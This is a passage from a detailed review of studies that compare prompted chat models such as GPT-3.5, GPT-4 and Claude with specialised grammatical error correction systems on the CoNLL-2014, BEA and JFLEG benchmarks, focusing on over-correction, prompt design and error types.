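The raters also agreed only moderately with one another. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 on the BEA-dev sentences and 0.41 on JFLEG. The BEA-dev sample may also be unusual, because the specialised system's F0.5 was only about one point higher than GPT-4's on it, compared with 20 points higher on the full BEA-test set.

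### Steering with examples and with wording

Two obvious ways to keep a model from rewriting too much are to tell it not to and to show it examples of small corrections. *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* (Loem, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023) tested both on text-davinci-003, which the paper calls GPT-3.

| Prompt | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 | BEA-test F0.5 | JFLEG GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
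| No examples | 56.05 | 53.07 | 64.51 |
| 16 examples | 57.06 | 57.41 | 67.02 |

These scores were higher than those of the systems Loem and colleagues chose for comparison, and their abstract presents GPT-3 as better than existing supervised methods. But the main supervised system was a fairly basic one they had trained themselves. It scored only 51.11 on CoNLL-2014 and 51.36 on BEA-test, far below the largest T5 of two years earlier.

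They then kept the instruction fixed and varied the number of examples from 2 to 64, the most that would fit in the model's input. On the JFLEG test set, the score generally rose, with a dip from 67.11 at 16 examples to 66.67 at 32, and reached 69.25 at 64. That is more than four points above GPT-4's record from a few months before. Fang and colleagues had seen no steady gain between one and five examples, so the benefit may only become clear with more than a handful, though the two studies used different models.

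Loem and colleagues wrote 30 instructions and tested them on JFLEG's development set to measure the effect of wording. Without examples, the ten instructions that asked for grammar correction averaged 65.54. Ten that asked for a paraphrase or a clearer version averaged 43.45, and ten irrelevant ones, such as a request to translate the sentence into Japanese, averaged 17.05. As the researchers added examples, the paraphrasing instructions closed much of the gap with the grammar correction instructions, which suggests that the examples were guiding the model's output.

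The next test compared minimal-edit and fluency correction by asking the model to revise the sentence either "with proper grammar" or "to improve fluency". Without examples, the grammar wording scored higher on CoNLL-2014, and the two scored about the same on JFLEG. With 16 examples, each wording scored higher on the test set it was meant for, the grammar wording on CoNLL-2014 and the fluency wording on JFLEG. The fluency wording also produced more changes, so wording alone has some effect on the model's corrections.

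Examples steered the model more than instructions did. Scores changed more when the researchers kept the instruction fixed and switched between examples from JFLEG and NUCLE (the Singapore essays with minimal corrections) than when they kept the examples fixed and switched the instruction. They suggest that an instruction is open to interpretation while an example is specific. That seems right, especially as "with proper grammar" is a weak way to ask for small changes, because it doesn't tell the model to leave anything alone.

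Even so, the prompted model was easier to steer than a specialised one. Loem and colleagues trained a translation-style system on data tagged for minimal or fluency correction, so that the tag could select the style. The system did not separate the two styles, and the fluency tag gave the higher score on both test sets.

They also described the writer to GPT-3, for instance as a beginner who makes many mistakes. Without examples, an accurate description generally improved the corrections, and a false one made them worse for most groups of writers. With 16 examples, an accurate description added little.

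### The scores side by side

Here are the best results from each study on each full test set, next to the best specialised single models from before ChatGPT:

| Model and study | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-test | JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, Fang and colleagues | 53.2 | 38.4 | 63.5 |
| text-davinci-003, Coyne and colleagues | – | 49.66 | 63.40 |
| gpt-4-0314, Coyne and colleagues | – | 52.79 | 65.02 |
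| text-davinci-003, Loem and colleagues | 57.06 | 57.41 | 69.25 |
| Best specialised single models | 68.75 | 75.88 | 64.7 |

The prompted models scored at least 11 points below the specialised systems on CoNLL-2014 and at least 18 below them on BEA-test, but came close to them or beat them on JFLEG. Where precision and recall were reported for ChatGPT, precision was low and recall was high. The models corrected many of the errors but also made many other edits, so missed errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

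Small differences between the scores mean much less. Loem and colleagues' ten correction instructions averaged 65.54 on JFLEG's development set, while Coyne and colleagues' best instruction scored 58.2 there with the same model and no examples. Since two groups' results differed by seven points on the same sentences, a record set by 0.3 points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

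The choice of prompts also makes the size of the shortfall somewhat uncertain. Wu and colleagues used only one prompt. Coyne and colleagues chose theirs on a fluency benchmark, and none of their ten instructions asked for minimal changes, so their BEA-test scores come from a prompt that wasn't designed for that test. However, Fang and colleagues asked the model to preserve the sentence structure, and it still over-corrected heavily.

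The human evaluations covered 20, 150 and 200 sentences, and none of the three studies reports using language teachers or learners as raters. Davis and colleagues call the results from Wu and colleagues and from Coyne and colleagues "tentative only".

All the general models came from OpenAI, which had not disclosed what it trained them on. Loem and colleagues warn that the test sentences may have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores. The results are also hard to check because model versions are available only for a short time. When Park and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on GPT-3.5, OpenAI had already withdrawn the version they needed. They used another version, which scored 58.0 on CoNLL-2014 with Fang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, six points more than the 2023 result.

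Small models that anyone can download have since caught up with the ChatGPT of 2023 on fluency. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, got 62.6 on JFLEG from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 with four examples. Minimal-edit correction has improved less consistently. Karpo and Chernodub gave three leading models of 2026 an adapted version of Coyne and colleagues' instruction, without examples. On CoNLL-2014, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.77, Gemini 3.1-Pro 48.30 and GPT-5.4 48.17. The last two scores are lower than the one text-davinci-003 got without examples three years earlier.

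## Larger comparisons from 2024

The 2023 tests covered only OpenAI's models, so other models might not have had the same shortfall. Few of the prompts had asked clearly for small changes, and each group had chosen different specialised systems for comparison. Two studies from 2024 addressed most of these limitations. Davis and colleagues tried many more models and prompts, while Omelianchuk and colleagues ran prompted and specialised systems on the same sentences with the same scoring programs. Both found a clear shortfall on minimal-edit tests, but its size depended considerably on the wording of the prompt.

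### Ten models and eleven prompts

Davis and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command) and seven that anyone can download. For each family of downloadable models, they used the largest version that would run on a server with two high-end graphics processors.

They collected eleven instructions from colleagues and earlier papers. The shortest was the single word "Grammar." The longest told the model that it was a grammatical error correction tool, and that it should change as few words as possible and not rephrase anything already grammatical. They narrowed the list in stages:

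1. They ran all eleven instructions, without examples, on 2,000 sentences from the FCE and BEA-2019 training data, and dropped four that did badly.
2. They ran the other seven on the development sets of FCE, JFLEG and BEA-2019.
3. They took the best three and added one, two, three or four examples to each, which made twelve few-shot prompts. They also tried Coyne and colleagues' prompt with its original two examples.
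4. They ran each model on the test sets with whichever prompt had suited it best on the matching development set. CoNLL-2014 has no matching set, so they used the BEA-dev choice for it.

| Model | Parameters | FCE test F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 | JFLEG test GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 7 billion | 35.8 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 46.3 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| InstructPalmyra | 20 billion | 39.6 | 49.9 | 57.2 |
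| OPT-IML | 30 billion | 40.0 | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 40 billion | 45.6 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | 37.4 | 51.7 | 56.0 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 70 billion | 45.4 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Command | Undisclosed | 40.8 | 53.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Undisclosed | 44.2 | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| Best specialised single system | – | 62.6 | 69.6 | 64.7 |

The best prompted score was lower than the best specialised score by 16.3 points on FCE, 12.4 on CoNLL-2014 and 2.2 on JFLEG. The bottom row is a demanding standard because it gives the highest published score on each test, each from a different system. The FCE system also takes the preceding sentence as input, whereas the prompted models were given one sentence at a time. However, these advantages do not easily explain differences of 12 and 16 points.

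The JFLEG result looks like a step back from 2023, when GPT-3.5 reached 69.25 with 64 examples. Davis and colleagues suggest that their prompts lowered the models' scores on this test by discouraging the rewriting that JFLEG rewards.

GPT-4 is missing from the table. It cost about ten times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time, so the researchers ran it only on the development sets and only without examples. It had the highest score on all three sets, with 47.4 on FCE, 51.0 on BEA-dev and 58.2 on JFLEG. The finding that several downloadable models beat the commercial ones on minimal-edit tests therefore covers only two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and Command.

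Flan-T5's lead on FCE is also due in large part to the metric. On the FCE development set, Flan-T5 made only about a fifth of the reference's corrections (recall 21.3), while GPT-3.5 made half (50.4). Flan-T5 still scored higher because its precision was 61.5, compared with 39.8 for GPT-3.5. On CoNLL-2014, Flan-T5 ranked near the bottom, 17.5 points behind GPT-3.5.

The same pattern shows up when the BEA-dev scores are split by the writer's level:

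| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 42.7 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.8 | 45.7 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4 did much better than Flan-T5 on learners' writing but worse on native speakers' essays. Flan-T5 edits sparingly, as do BLOOMZ and OPT-IML, which also did best on native writing. Sparing edits presumably help more when there is less to correct, but that doesn't explain why all ten models did worse on advanced learners' writing than on beginners'.

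### What the prompts and examples changed

No prompt was best for every model. Across the ten models and three development sets, the long "correction tool" instruction gave the top score in 18 of 30 cases, with or without examples. Coyne and colleagues' instruction, which contains no request for small changes, gave the top score in nine, five of them on JFLEG, where freer rewriting is an advantage.

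More detailed prompts generally worked better. Two of the eleven prompts cast the model as an English language teacher with a text from a student. One of these, among the four that the researchers dropped, asked for the corrections that would best help the student learn. The other, which made the final three, asked for "only necessary changes", no comments, and the original text back if it had no errors.

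Adding examples to the prompt was much less dependable. Davis and colleagues tested nine models with and without examples. Five did best without them on the FCE development set, three on JFLEG and three on BEA-dev. This is compatible with the steady gains that Loem and colleagues found in 2023, since they used up to 64 examples and Davis and colleagues stopped at four. Davis and colleagues also gave every model the same examples in the same order, so different examples or a different order might have worked better.

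Some of the low scores have little to do with grammar. OPT-IML scored close to zero with three of the prompts because it returned nothing for most sentences. Llama 2 chat added remarks such as "Sure! Here" to its corrections, and Falcon tended to follow a correction with a new learner sentence it had made up. The researchers wrote rules to remove this extra text and acknowledge that the quality of such rules affects the scores. Falcon and Llama 2 may therefore be slightly better at correction than the table shows.

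### The same sentences and the same scorers

Davis and colleagues took their scores for specialised systems from other papers, while Omelianchuk and colleagues evaluated every system themselves, using the usual scorer for each test set. Most of Omelianchuk's team worked at Grammarly, which developed GECToR and so had an interest in the outcome. But the team published its code and every system's output, so others can check the scores.

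GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to fix all mistakes in the text, including those in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and to return it unchanged if there were none. The instructions did not mention keeping the writer's wording. The models had to answer through function calling, which makes a model fill in fields that a program can read, so stray remarks should have been much less of a problem than in earlier tests.

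| System | CoNLL-2014 P | R | F0.5 | BEA-dev P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 56.0 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| GECToR-2024 | 75.0 | 44.7 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 37.2 | 56.3 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 70.9 | 56.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

GECToR-2024 beat GPT-4 by 7.8 points on CoNLL-2014 and 13.3 on BEA-dev, although it has only about 300 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The Llama 2 chat models did worse than either GPT model, with the 13-billion-parameter version scoring 50.4 on CoNLL-2014 and 32.7 on BEA-dev. Omelianchuk and colleagues treat 60 on CoNLL-2014 as the minimum score for a satisfactory system, without explaining why, and no prompted model reached it.

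The comparison with T5 is more damaging to the case for the chat models. In 2023 they had at least corrected more errors than the specialised systems, but they had little of that advantage over the largest T5. Its recall was higher than GPT-4's on both test sets and about level with GPT-3.5's.

Because BEA-dev has one reference per sentence, its figures can be converted into edit counts. For every 100 edits in the reference, GPT-4 made about 106, of which 45 matched the reference. T5 made about 84, of which 51 matched, and GECToR-2024 made about 58, of which 37 matched. T5 made more of the annotators' corrections than GPT-4 did, with roughly half as many unmatched edits (33 against 61).

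All these systems score lower on BEA-dev than on CoNLL-2014, but the prompted models drop the most. GPT-4 loses 15 points, compared with 9 for T5. One likely reason is that CoNLL-2014 has a second reference correction that a free rewrite might match. Another is that about 90% of CoNLL-2014 sentences contain an error, compared with 64% in BEA-dev. The remaining BEA-dev sentences need no correction, so editing them can only lower the score.

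The reasoning test is also more informative than Fang and colleagues' 2023 test, which didn't let ChatGPT write out its steps. When Omelianchuk and colleagues made GPT-3.5 give its reasoning before the correction, its F0.5 didn't change on CoNLL-2014 and fell by 0.9 on BEA-dev. GPT-3.5 was not built to reason at length, so this result may not hold for later models that were. But when Karpo and Chernodub ran GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort with a plain instruction, it scored about eight points lower on CoNLL-2014 than GPT-3.5 had in Omelianchuk and colleagues' study.

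### Eight points from the prompt

Both 2024 studies tested the same version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) on BEA-dev with no examples in the prompt, and scored its output with ERRANT. It got 43.0 with Omelianchuk and colleagues' short instruction and 51.0 with the "correction tool" instruction. The prompt probably explains most of the difference, though the set-ups also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers extracted the answers.

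If so, GPT-4 scored about 13 points below GECToR-2024 when prompted as an ordinary user would prompt it, and about 5 points below when carefully instructed to avoid unnecessary changes. Part of the gap in the earliest tests came from a misunderstanding about the task. The rest was harder to remove. Davis and colleagues tried prompts ranging from one word to a full paragraph, and no model they tested reached 56.3.

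GPT-3.5 gained less. The same version scored 39.4 on BEA-dev in one study and 43.9 in the other, where it also had an example to follow. On CoNLL-2014, it scored 56.5 and 57.2.

### Ensembles, and GPT-4 as a judge

Omelianchuk and colleagues also built a stronger specialised system by combining their seven best single models: GECToR-2024, the largest T5, two fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models and three others. The combined system kept only the edits that at least four of the seven proposed. It scored 71.8 on CoNLL-2014 and 81.4 on BEA-test, both records at the time. On BEA-dev it scored 62.9, almost 20 points more than GPT-4 with the short instruction.

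They then used GPT-4 to choose between corrections rather than write its own. They showed it the original sentence and three specialised systems' corrections, labelled with letters, and asked for the letter of the best one. They repeated this four times with the corrections shuffled, in case the order affected its choice.

| GPT-4's task | CoNLL-2014 P | R | F0.5 | BEA-dev P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
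| Correcting the sentence | 59.0 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Choosing among three corrections | 72.4 | 58.3 | 69.1 | 59.7 | 52.3 | 58.1 |

As a judge, GPT-4 scored 11 points higher on CoNLL-2014 and 15 points higher on BEA-dev. Most of that gain comes from the specialised systems, which had already made the corrections. But on CoNLL-2014 GPT-4's choices also beat the best of the three candidates, which scored 67.9 alone, so its selection also contributed to the gain. On BEA-dev its choices scored just below T5's 58.6. GPT-4 tended to choose versions with more corrections, and its recall was higher than any of the three systems' on both sets. It did slightly worse when choosing from all seven candidates.

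The study's highest CoNLL-2014 score, 72.8, also used GPT-4's choices. It came from a second vote among three sets of corrections: the seven-model vote's, GPT-4's choices, and those of a small model trained to rate corrections. Without GPT-4, the score was 0.3 points lower, at 72.5. On BEA-test, the second vote scored 81.1, a little below the simple vote among seven models.

### Newer models with no special prompting

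The models in both studies dated from 2023 or earlier. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, repeated the zero-shot test with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. They compared them with the specialised systems that Omelianchuk and colleagues had evaluated. These are the results on BEA-dev:

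| System | F0.5 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 48.3 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3 | 76.8 |
| GECToR | 56.3 | 76.9 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 58.6 | 82.3 |

All three newer models scored higher than the 43.0 GPT-4 got with the short instruction, but lower than the 51.0 it got with the careful one. The paper does not give the wording of its prompt, so it is unclear which GPT-4 score is the fairer comparison. The best of the three scored seven points lower than a tagger with a tiny fraction of its parameters.

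The difference is smaller on GLEU but not reversed. DeepSeek-V3 matched GECToR but scored well below T5. Because the references here are minimal corrections, a good rewrite does little to raise a model's score, even on GLEU.

On CoNLL-2014, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.2, below GECToR's 63.1. Labib and colleagues scored this set with ERRANT rather than the usual M2 scorer, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the others for CoNLL-2014. They also warn that the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, in which case the true shortfall would be larger.

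Small models have improved more clearly. Goto and colleagues tested three downloadable models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using the "correction tool" instruction and the four examples from Davis and colleagues. On BEA-test, Llama 3.1 scored 54.0, Qwen3 56.3 and Gemma 2 59.5. All three beat GPT-4's score of 52.79, which Coyne and colleagues had obtained three years earlier with a less suitable prompt. GECToR-2024 scores 73.1 on the same test.

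The most recent plain-instruction test, by Karpo and Chernodub (September 2026), contains one exception to the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.2 on BEA-dev, level with GECToR-2024, though it was about five points behind on CoNLL-2014. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published plain-instruction scores on these benchmarks for the models released since.

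## Why prompted chat models fell short

Prompted chat models fell short mainly because they changed text that the annotators had left alone. They also missed errors, especially in word choice, but trained systems miss many of the same ones. The usual explanation for the extra changes is that chat models' training favours fluent, common phrasing. Researchers have mostly inferred this from the models' output rather than tested it directly.

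### Changes the annotators didn't make

Some over-corrections are much worse than others, and Goto and colleagues give an example from BEA-dev that contains several kinds. The learner wrote *when the semester start* and went on to say that students *can not* escape the lure of sunshine, *beach* and *travelling*. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 correctly changed *start* to *starts*. It also shortened *can not* to *can't*, inserted *the* before *beach* and respelled *travelling* as *traveling*. It then began a new input sentence of its own and added irrelevant text.

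Shortening *can not* is harmless. So is replacing *chances* with *opportunities*, as ChatGPT did in 2023, though a learner might wrongly conclude that the original was a mistake. Respelling *travelling* changes the dialect, since that spelling is correct in British English. Davis and colleagues worry that general models will "correct" dialect forms more widely, but they did not measure how often this happens.

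Some models added irrelevant text to their corrections instead of following the requested format. This lowered some of the early scores, but it can't explain much of the shortfall in recent tests. Karpo and Chernodub made every model return its corrections in fixed fields that a program checks, so the models had little room to add remarks. With a plain instruction, precision on BEA-dev was still often below 45.

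The most serious failures are changes of meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that America was not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

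The main prompts in that study also contained an expert's advice on improving the essay, which gave some reason to change the content. But the students had received the same advice and changed much less. When the researchers left the advice out, the shifts in emotional language were larger.

Single sentences seem to be safer. In *GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction*, Katinskaia and Yangarber (2024) tested the model in seven languages and used a separate program to measure how close in meaning each correction was to the original. In English the corrections stayed close, and on CoNLL-2014 they were sometimes closer than the human references. But such a measure can easily miss a reversed comparison or a changed tense, because most of the words stay the same.

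None of these studies counts harmless over-corrections separately from those that change the meaning. The 2023 tally of 30 over-corrections in 20 sentences doesn't distinguish between them, and neither does F0.5, so a low precision figure can't show how much a model damages a text.

### Why the models rewrite

Chat models go through two main stages of training. In the first, they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and so to give common phrasing a high probability. In the second, called instruction tuning, developers train them on examples of requests and good replies. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the models towards replies that people rate highly.

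Either stage of training could encourage rewriting. To leave *the possibility to know people* unchanged, a model has to give *know* a higher probability than *meet*, although *meet* is much more common in such a phrase. The instruction to correct only errors favours copying, but the first stage favours the common phrase, and raters in the second may well prefer the more polished reply. Specialised systems, by contrast, are trained on many thousands of sentences in which the correct output is the learner's own wording.

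Katinskaia and Yangarber provide some evidence about the first stage. They used GPT-2, an older model trained only to predict the next word, to compare the probability of GPT-3.5's corrections with that of the human references. The correction was more probable than the reference for 54.7% of BEA-dev sentences and 57.2% of CoNLL-2014 sentences, so GPT-3.5 seems to lean slightly towards more probable text than the annotators wrote.

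GPT-3.5 also tends towards heavier correction when it only chooses between corrections written by another system. The same researchers had it rank five candidate corrections from a specialised system by grammatical correctness. On CoNLL-2014, its choices had higher recall than the specialised system's own first choices (52.4 compared with 44.9) but lower precision (59.9 compared with 68.6). Over-correction therefore can't result only from generating a sentence word by word.

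Most of the evidence about the second stage comes from research outside error correction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that instruction tuning changes a model's linguistic profile. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines why models overuse a figure of speech in which a writer replaces a word with a stronger one ("a problem, or rather a crisis"). It calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source, but presents this as an inference. In support, it mainly cites a study by Juzek and Ward of words such as *delve*, whose results were consistent with a role for human feedback but did not establish the cause.

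Davis and colleagues' scores offer a closer comparison, although the researchers did not design it as a test of the cause. On the FCE development set, their instruction-tuned models behaved very differently:

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 7 billion | 47.5 | 16.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 61.5 | 21.3 |
| OPT-IML | 30 billion | 55.9 | 18.2 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 70 billion | 39.6 | 43.2 |
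| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | 30.4 | 42.8 |

The first three models missed most errors but made relatively few wrong edits, so instruction tuning doesn't always lead to over-correction. This may be because their developers tuned them mainly on standard language-processing tasks, many with short fixed answers, rather than on open-ended conversation. They are also the smaller models in the table, so size could be the reason instead.

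Llama 2 chat and Stable Beluga 2 are the same size, and both started from Llama 2. Meta trained the chat version with human feedback, whereas Stable Beluga 2 learned from written examples of instructions and answers. They corrected about the same share of errors, but Llama 2 chat's precision was nine points lower. This could be because human feedback encouraged rewriting, but the stray text that Llama 2 chat added may also have lowered its precision.

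A proper test would give the same sentences and examples to one model before instruction tuning, after it, and after training on human feedback. If the number of unneeded changes stayed the same after the human feedback stage, that stage could not be the cause. None of the English studies described here has run this test.

### Errors the models correct well and badly

Prompted chat models have other weaknesses besides over-correction. The table shows results by error type on BEA-dev. The F0.5 scores are for GPT-3.5 and come from Davis and colleagues, while the other columns come from Labib and colleagues. "Corrected" is the percentage of errors that the model fixed. "False" appears to be the percentage of a model's edits of that type that did not match the reference. DeepSeek-V3 was only prompted, but the GPT-4o figures appear to come from a version the researchers fine-tuned for correction.

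| Error type | GPT-3.5, F0.5 | DeepSeek, corrected | GPT-4o, corrected | DeepSeek, false | GPT-4o, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 76.9 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Missing article or other determiner | 62.0 | 74.8 | 82.0 | 26.5 | 19.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 57.1 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 38.6 | 27.0 |
| Singular or plural noun | 57.0 | 73.3 | 80.6 | 35.3 | 24.0 |
| Wrong preposition | 48.8 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
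| Missing punctuation | 47.5 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 38.4 | 21.1 |
| Verb tense | 47.1 | 45.8 | 65.7 | 21.2 | 22.8 |
| Wrong noun | 26.1 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 30.2 |
| Wrong verb | 25.3 | 26.9 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 19.3 |

The models do best on errors that can be corrected with a rule or a dictionary, and worst on wrongly chosen nouns and verbs. Falcon and Stable Beluga 2, the other two models that Davis and colleagues analysed by error type, show the same pattern. Part of the reason is that BEA-dev has only one reference correction per sentence, while a badly chosen verb may have several good replacements.

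Specialised systems are also weak at correcting word choice. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still corrected fewer than half of the wrong nouns and verbs. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction Based on Language Proficiency*, Zeng, Kuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the much weaker GPT-2, which corrected only 10 to 16% of wrong verbs, depending on the writer's proficiency.

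The prompted model, DeepSeek, differed from GPT-4o more clearly in its false edits than in the errors it corrected. It corrected as many spelling errors as GPT-4o and more agreement errors, but a larger share of its edits were wrong for every type in the table except verb tense. Of its punctuation deletions, 70.8% did not match the reference, compared with 41.2% for GPT-4o. Over-correction therefore includes more than replacing plain words with more elegant ones.

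Labib and colleagues found that more than half of the adjectives and adverbs the models inserted were wrong. They suggest that pre-training on web text, which is full of description, pushes models towards elaboration, but they did not test this. The numbers are probably tiny, since the published percentages for GPT-4o are consistent with 17 inserted adjectives, nine of them wrong, in 4,384 sentences. The error rate for these insertions was above half even in the fine-tuned models.

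Human judgements bring out some errors that the models leave in place. Katinskaia and Yangarber showed two annotators 200 English sentences, of which 70% were GPT-3.5's corrections and the rest human references, without telling them which were which. The annotators found 86.5% of the sentences grammatically acceptable. Most of the remaining problems involved hyphens, articles, prepositions and tense. (The paper's summary also mentions links between words, but the detailed results connect that problem with Russian, where a verb can require a particular case or preposition.)

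In one example, a learner wrote *things don't happened like what I hoped*. GPT-3.5 produced *things don't happen like what I hoped*, which repairs the verb form but puts a past event in the present tense. In another, it left *the dangers and brutalism of the sport* unchanged, although brutalism is a style of architecture and the writer meant *brutality*. T5 and GECToR made similar mistakes in Qorib and Ng's 2022 study.

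This evaluation was small, and the 86.5% figure doesn't separate GPT-3.5's sentences from the human ones. The paper's automatic scores by error type are also lowest for nouns, but most of them are too high to be consistent with the overall precision of 47.4 reported for the same test set. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the error types than for judging how well GPT-3.5 handled each one.

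### Why advanced writing is harder

Seven of the ten models that Davis and colleagues tested did best on beginners' writing. The other three, which edit sparingly, did best on native speakers' essays. All ten did worse on advanced learners' writing than on beginners' or native speakers' writing.

A model can score lower on better writing just because that writing contains fewer errors. Suppose a model corrects half of all errors and makes 30 unneeded changes per 100 sentences, whoever wrote them. If beginners make 120 errors in 100 sentences, the model makes 60 right edits and 30 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 0.67 and an F0.5 of 62.5. If advanced learners make only 40 errors, it makes 20 right edits and still 30 wrong ones. Its recall is 0.50 in both cases, but its precision falls to 0.40 and its F0.5 to 41.7.

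Zeng and colleagues published counts that roughly fit this pattern. They ran GECToR, T5 and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model prompted with four examples, on the learner sentences in BEA-dev, which include a similar number from each proficiency level.

| Writer's level | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | GPT-3.5 precision | GECToR right | GECToR wrong | GECToR precision | T5 right | T5 wrong | T5 precision |
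|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1,330 | 2,328 | 36.4 | 1,046 | 632 | 62.3 | 1,338 | 741 | 64.4 |
| Intermediate | 1,089 | 2,424 | 31.0 | 785 | 458 | 63.2 | 1,018 | 620 | 62.2 |
| Advanced | 457 | 1,870 | 19.6 | 315 | 208 | 60.2 | 377 | 351 | 51.8 |

GPT-3.5 made two-thirds fewer correct edits in advanced learners' writing than in beginners' writing, because there were fewer errors to correct, but only a fifth fewer wrong edits. Wrong edits were therefore a much larger share of its total in advanced writing. GECToR's wrong edits also fell by two-thirds, so its precision hardly changed, and T5 was between the two. Zeng and colleagues conclude that over-correction happens mainly in advanced writing, but for GPT-3.5 this is true only of the share of edits that were wrong, not the number.

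The counts for GPT-3.5 give little support to the alternative explanation that advanced learners make subtler errors. Its recall fell only from 45.2 for beginners to 42.2 for advanced learners. Wrongly chosen verbs, one of the hardest types of error, also made up a slightly smaller share of advanced learners' errors in the training data (3.2%, against 4.2% for beginners).

The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers used their own scoring program instead of ERRANT, and their GPT-3.5 scores are lower than those in other studies. Their prompts that included examples also did not ask for small changes.

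Rare errors also can't explain the whole pattern in Davis and colleagues' results, because the models did better again on native writing. Perhaps native phrasing is already close to what the models would write, which leaves them less to change. That would fit the idea that the models favour common phrasing, but native speakers' errors may also be easier to correct. Zeng and colleagues' figures can't settle this, because the row they label as native repeats the totals for the three learner levels.

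### Detecting errors and leaving the rest alone

High recall suggests that chat models can detect many errors and that their main problem is making unnecessary changes. Park and colleagues built on this idea by prompting a general model to over-correct, which raised its recall, and then having a small trained model revise the result. The combination scored 67.8 for recall, 78.0 for precision and 75.7 for F0.5 on BEA-test. The over-corrected text evidently contained many of the needed corrections, although the trained model may have added some of its own.

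Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Errors*, looked for information about errors inside two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a first correction, and the researchers record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word inside the model.
2. They compare the correction with the original to find which words the model changed and which it copied.
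3. They subtract the hidden states of copied words from those of changed words in the same sentence.
4. They apply principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which such differences vary most.

Position along the first direction separated correct words from errors, accurately classifying over 98% of correct words and over 65% of errors. The second direction carried some information about the type of error. In a small test on sentences about sport and art with two kinds of tense error, the two directions together grouped the sentences by type of error rather than by topic.

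The signal was also somewhat related to over-correction, as edits with a small value on the first direction were more often unneeded or wrong than those with a large value. The researchers then used these representations to find training examples with similar errors and put them in the prompt. Llama 3.1 scored 57.6 on BEA-test with this method, compared with 48.2 for the best other method of choosing examples. Part of that gain came from including eight random examples in the prompt for the first correction. Without them, the score was 53.8.

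These models contain usable information about errors, and some of it distinguishes good edits from bad ones. This doesn't show that a model represents an edit as unnecessary and makes it anyway. The researchers built the directions from the model's own edits, so the first direction may partly reflect whether the model is about to change a word, whatever the reason. They also didn't test whether altering the signal stops over-correction.

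At these detection rates, a detector checking a 1,000-word text with 100 wrong words would miss 35 of them and wrongly flag 18 correct words. On CoNLL-2014, the method scored 59.0, about ten points below the best fine-tuned model in the paper's comparison. It made about 12% fewer wrong edits there than the strongest rival method. The paper's figure of nearly 30% comes from its Romanian results.

In Karpo and Chernodub's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BEA-dev, an instruction to make minimal edits removed needed changes as well as unneeded ones. It raised precision from 57.6 to 70.2 but cut recall from 51.1 to 30.7, and F0.5 barely changed. For every 100 edits in the reference, the model made about 45 fewer edits than before, and 20 of those it dropped had been right. Adding eight worked examples brought recall back up to 40.6, with precision at 66.1. The model had therefore lacked information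 about which changes the annotators would have made, as well as restraint.

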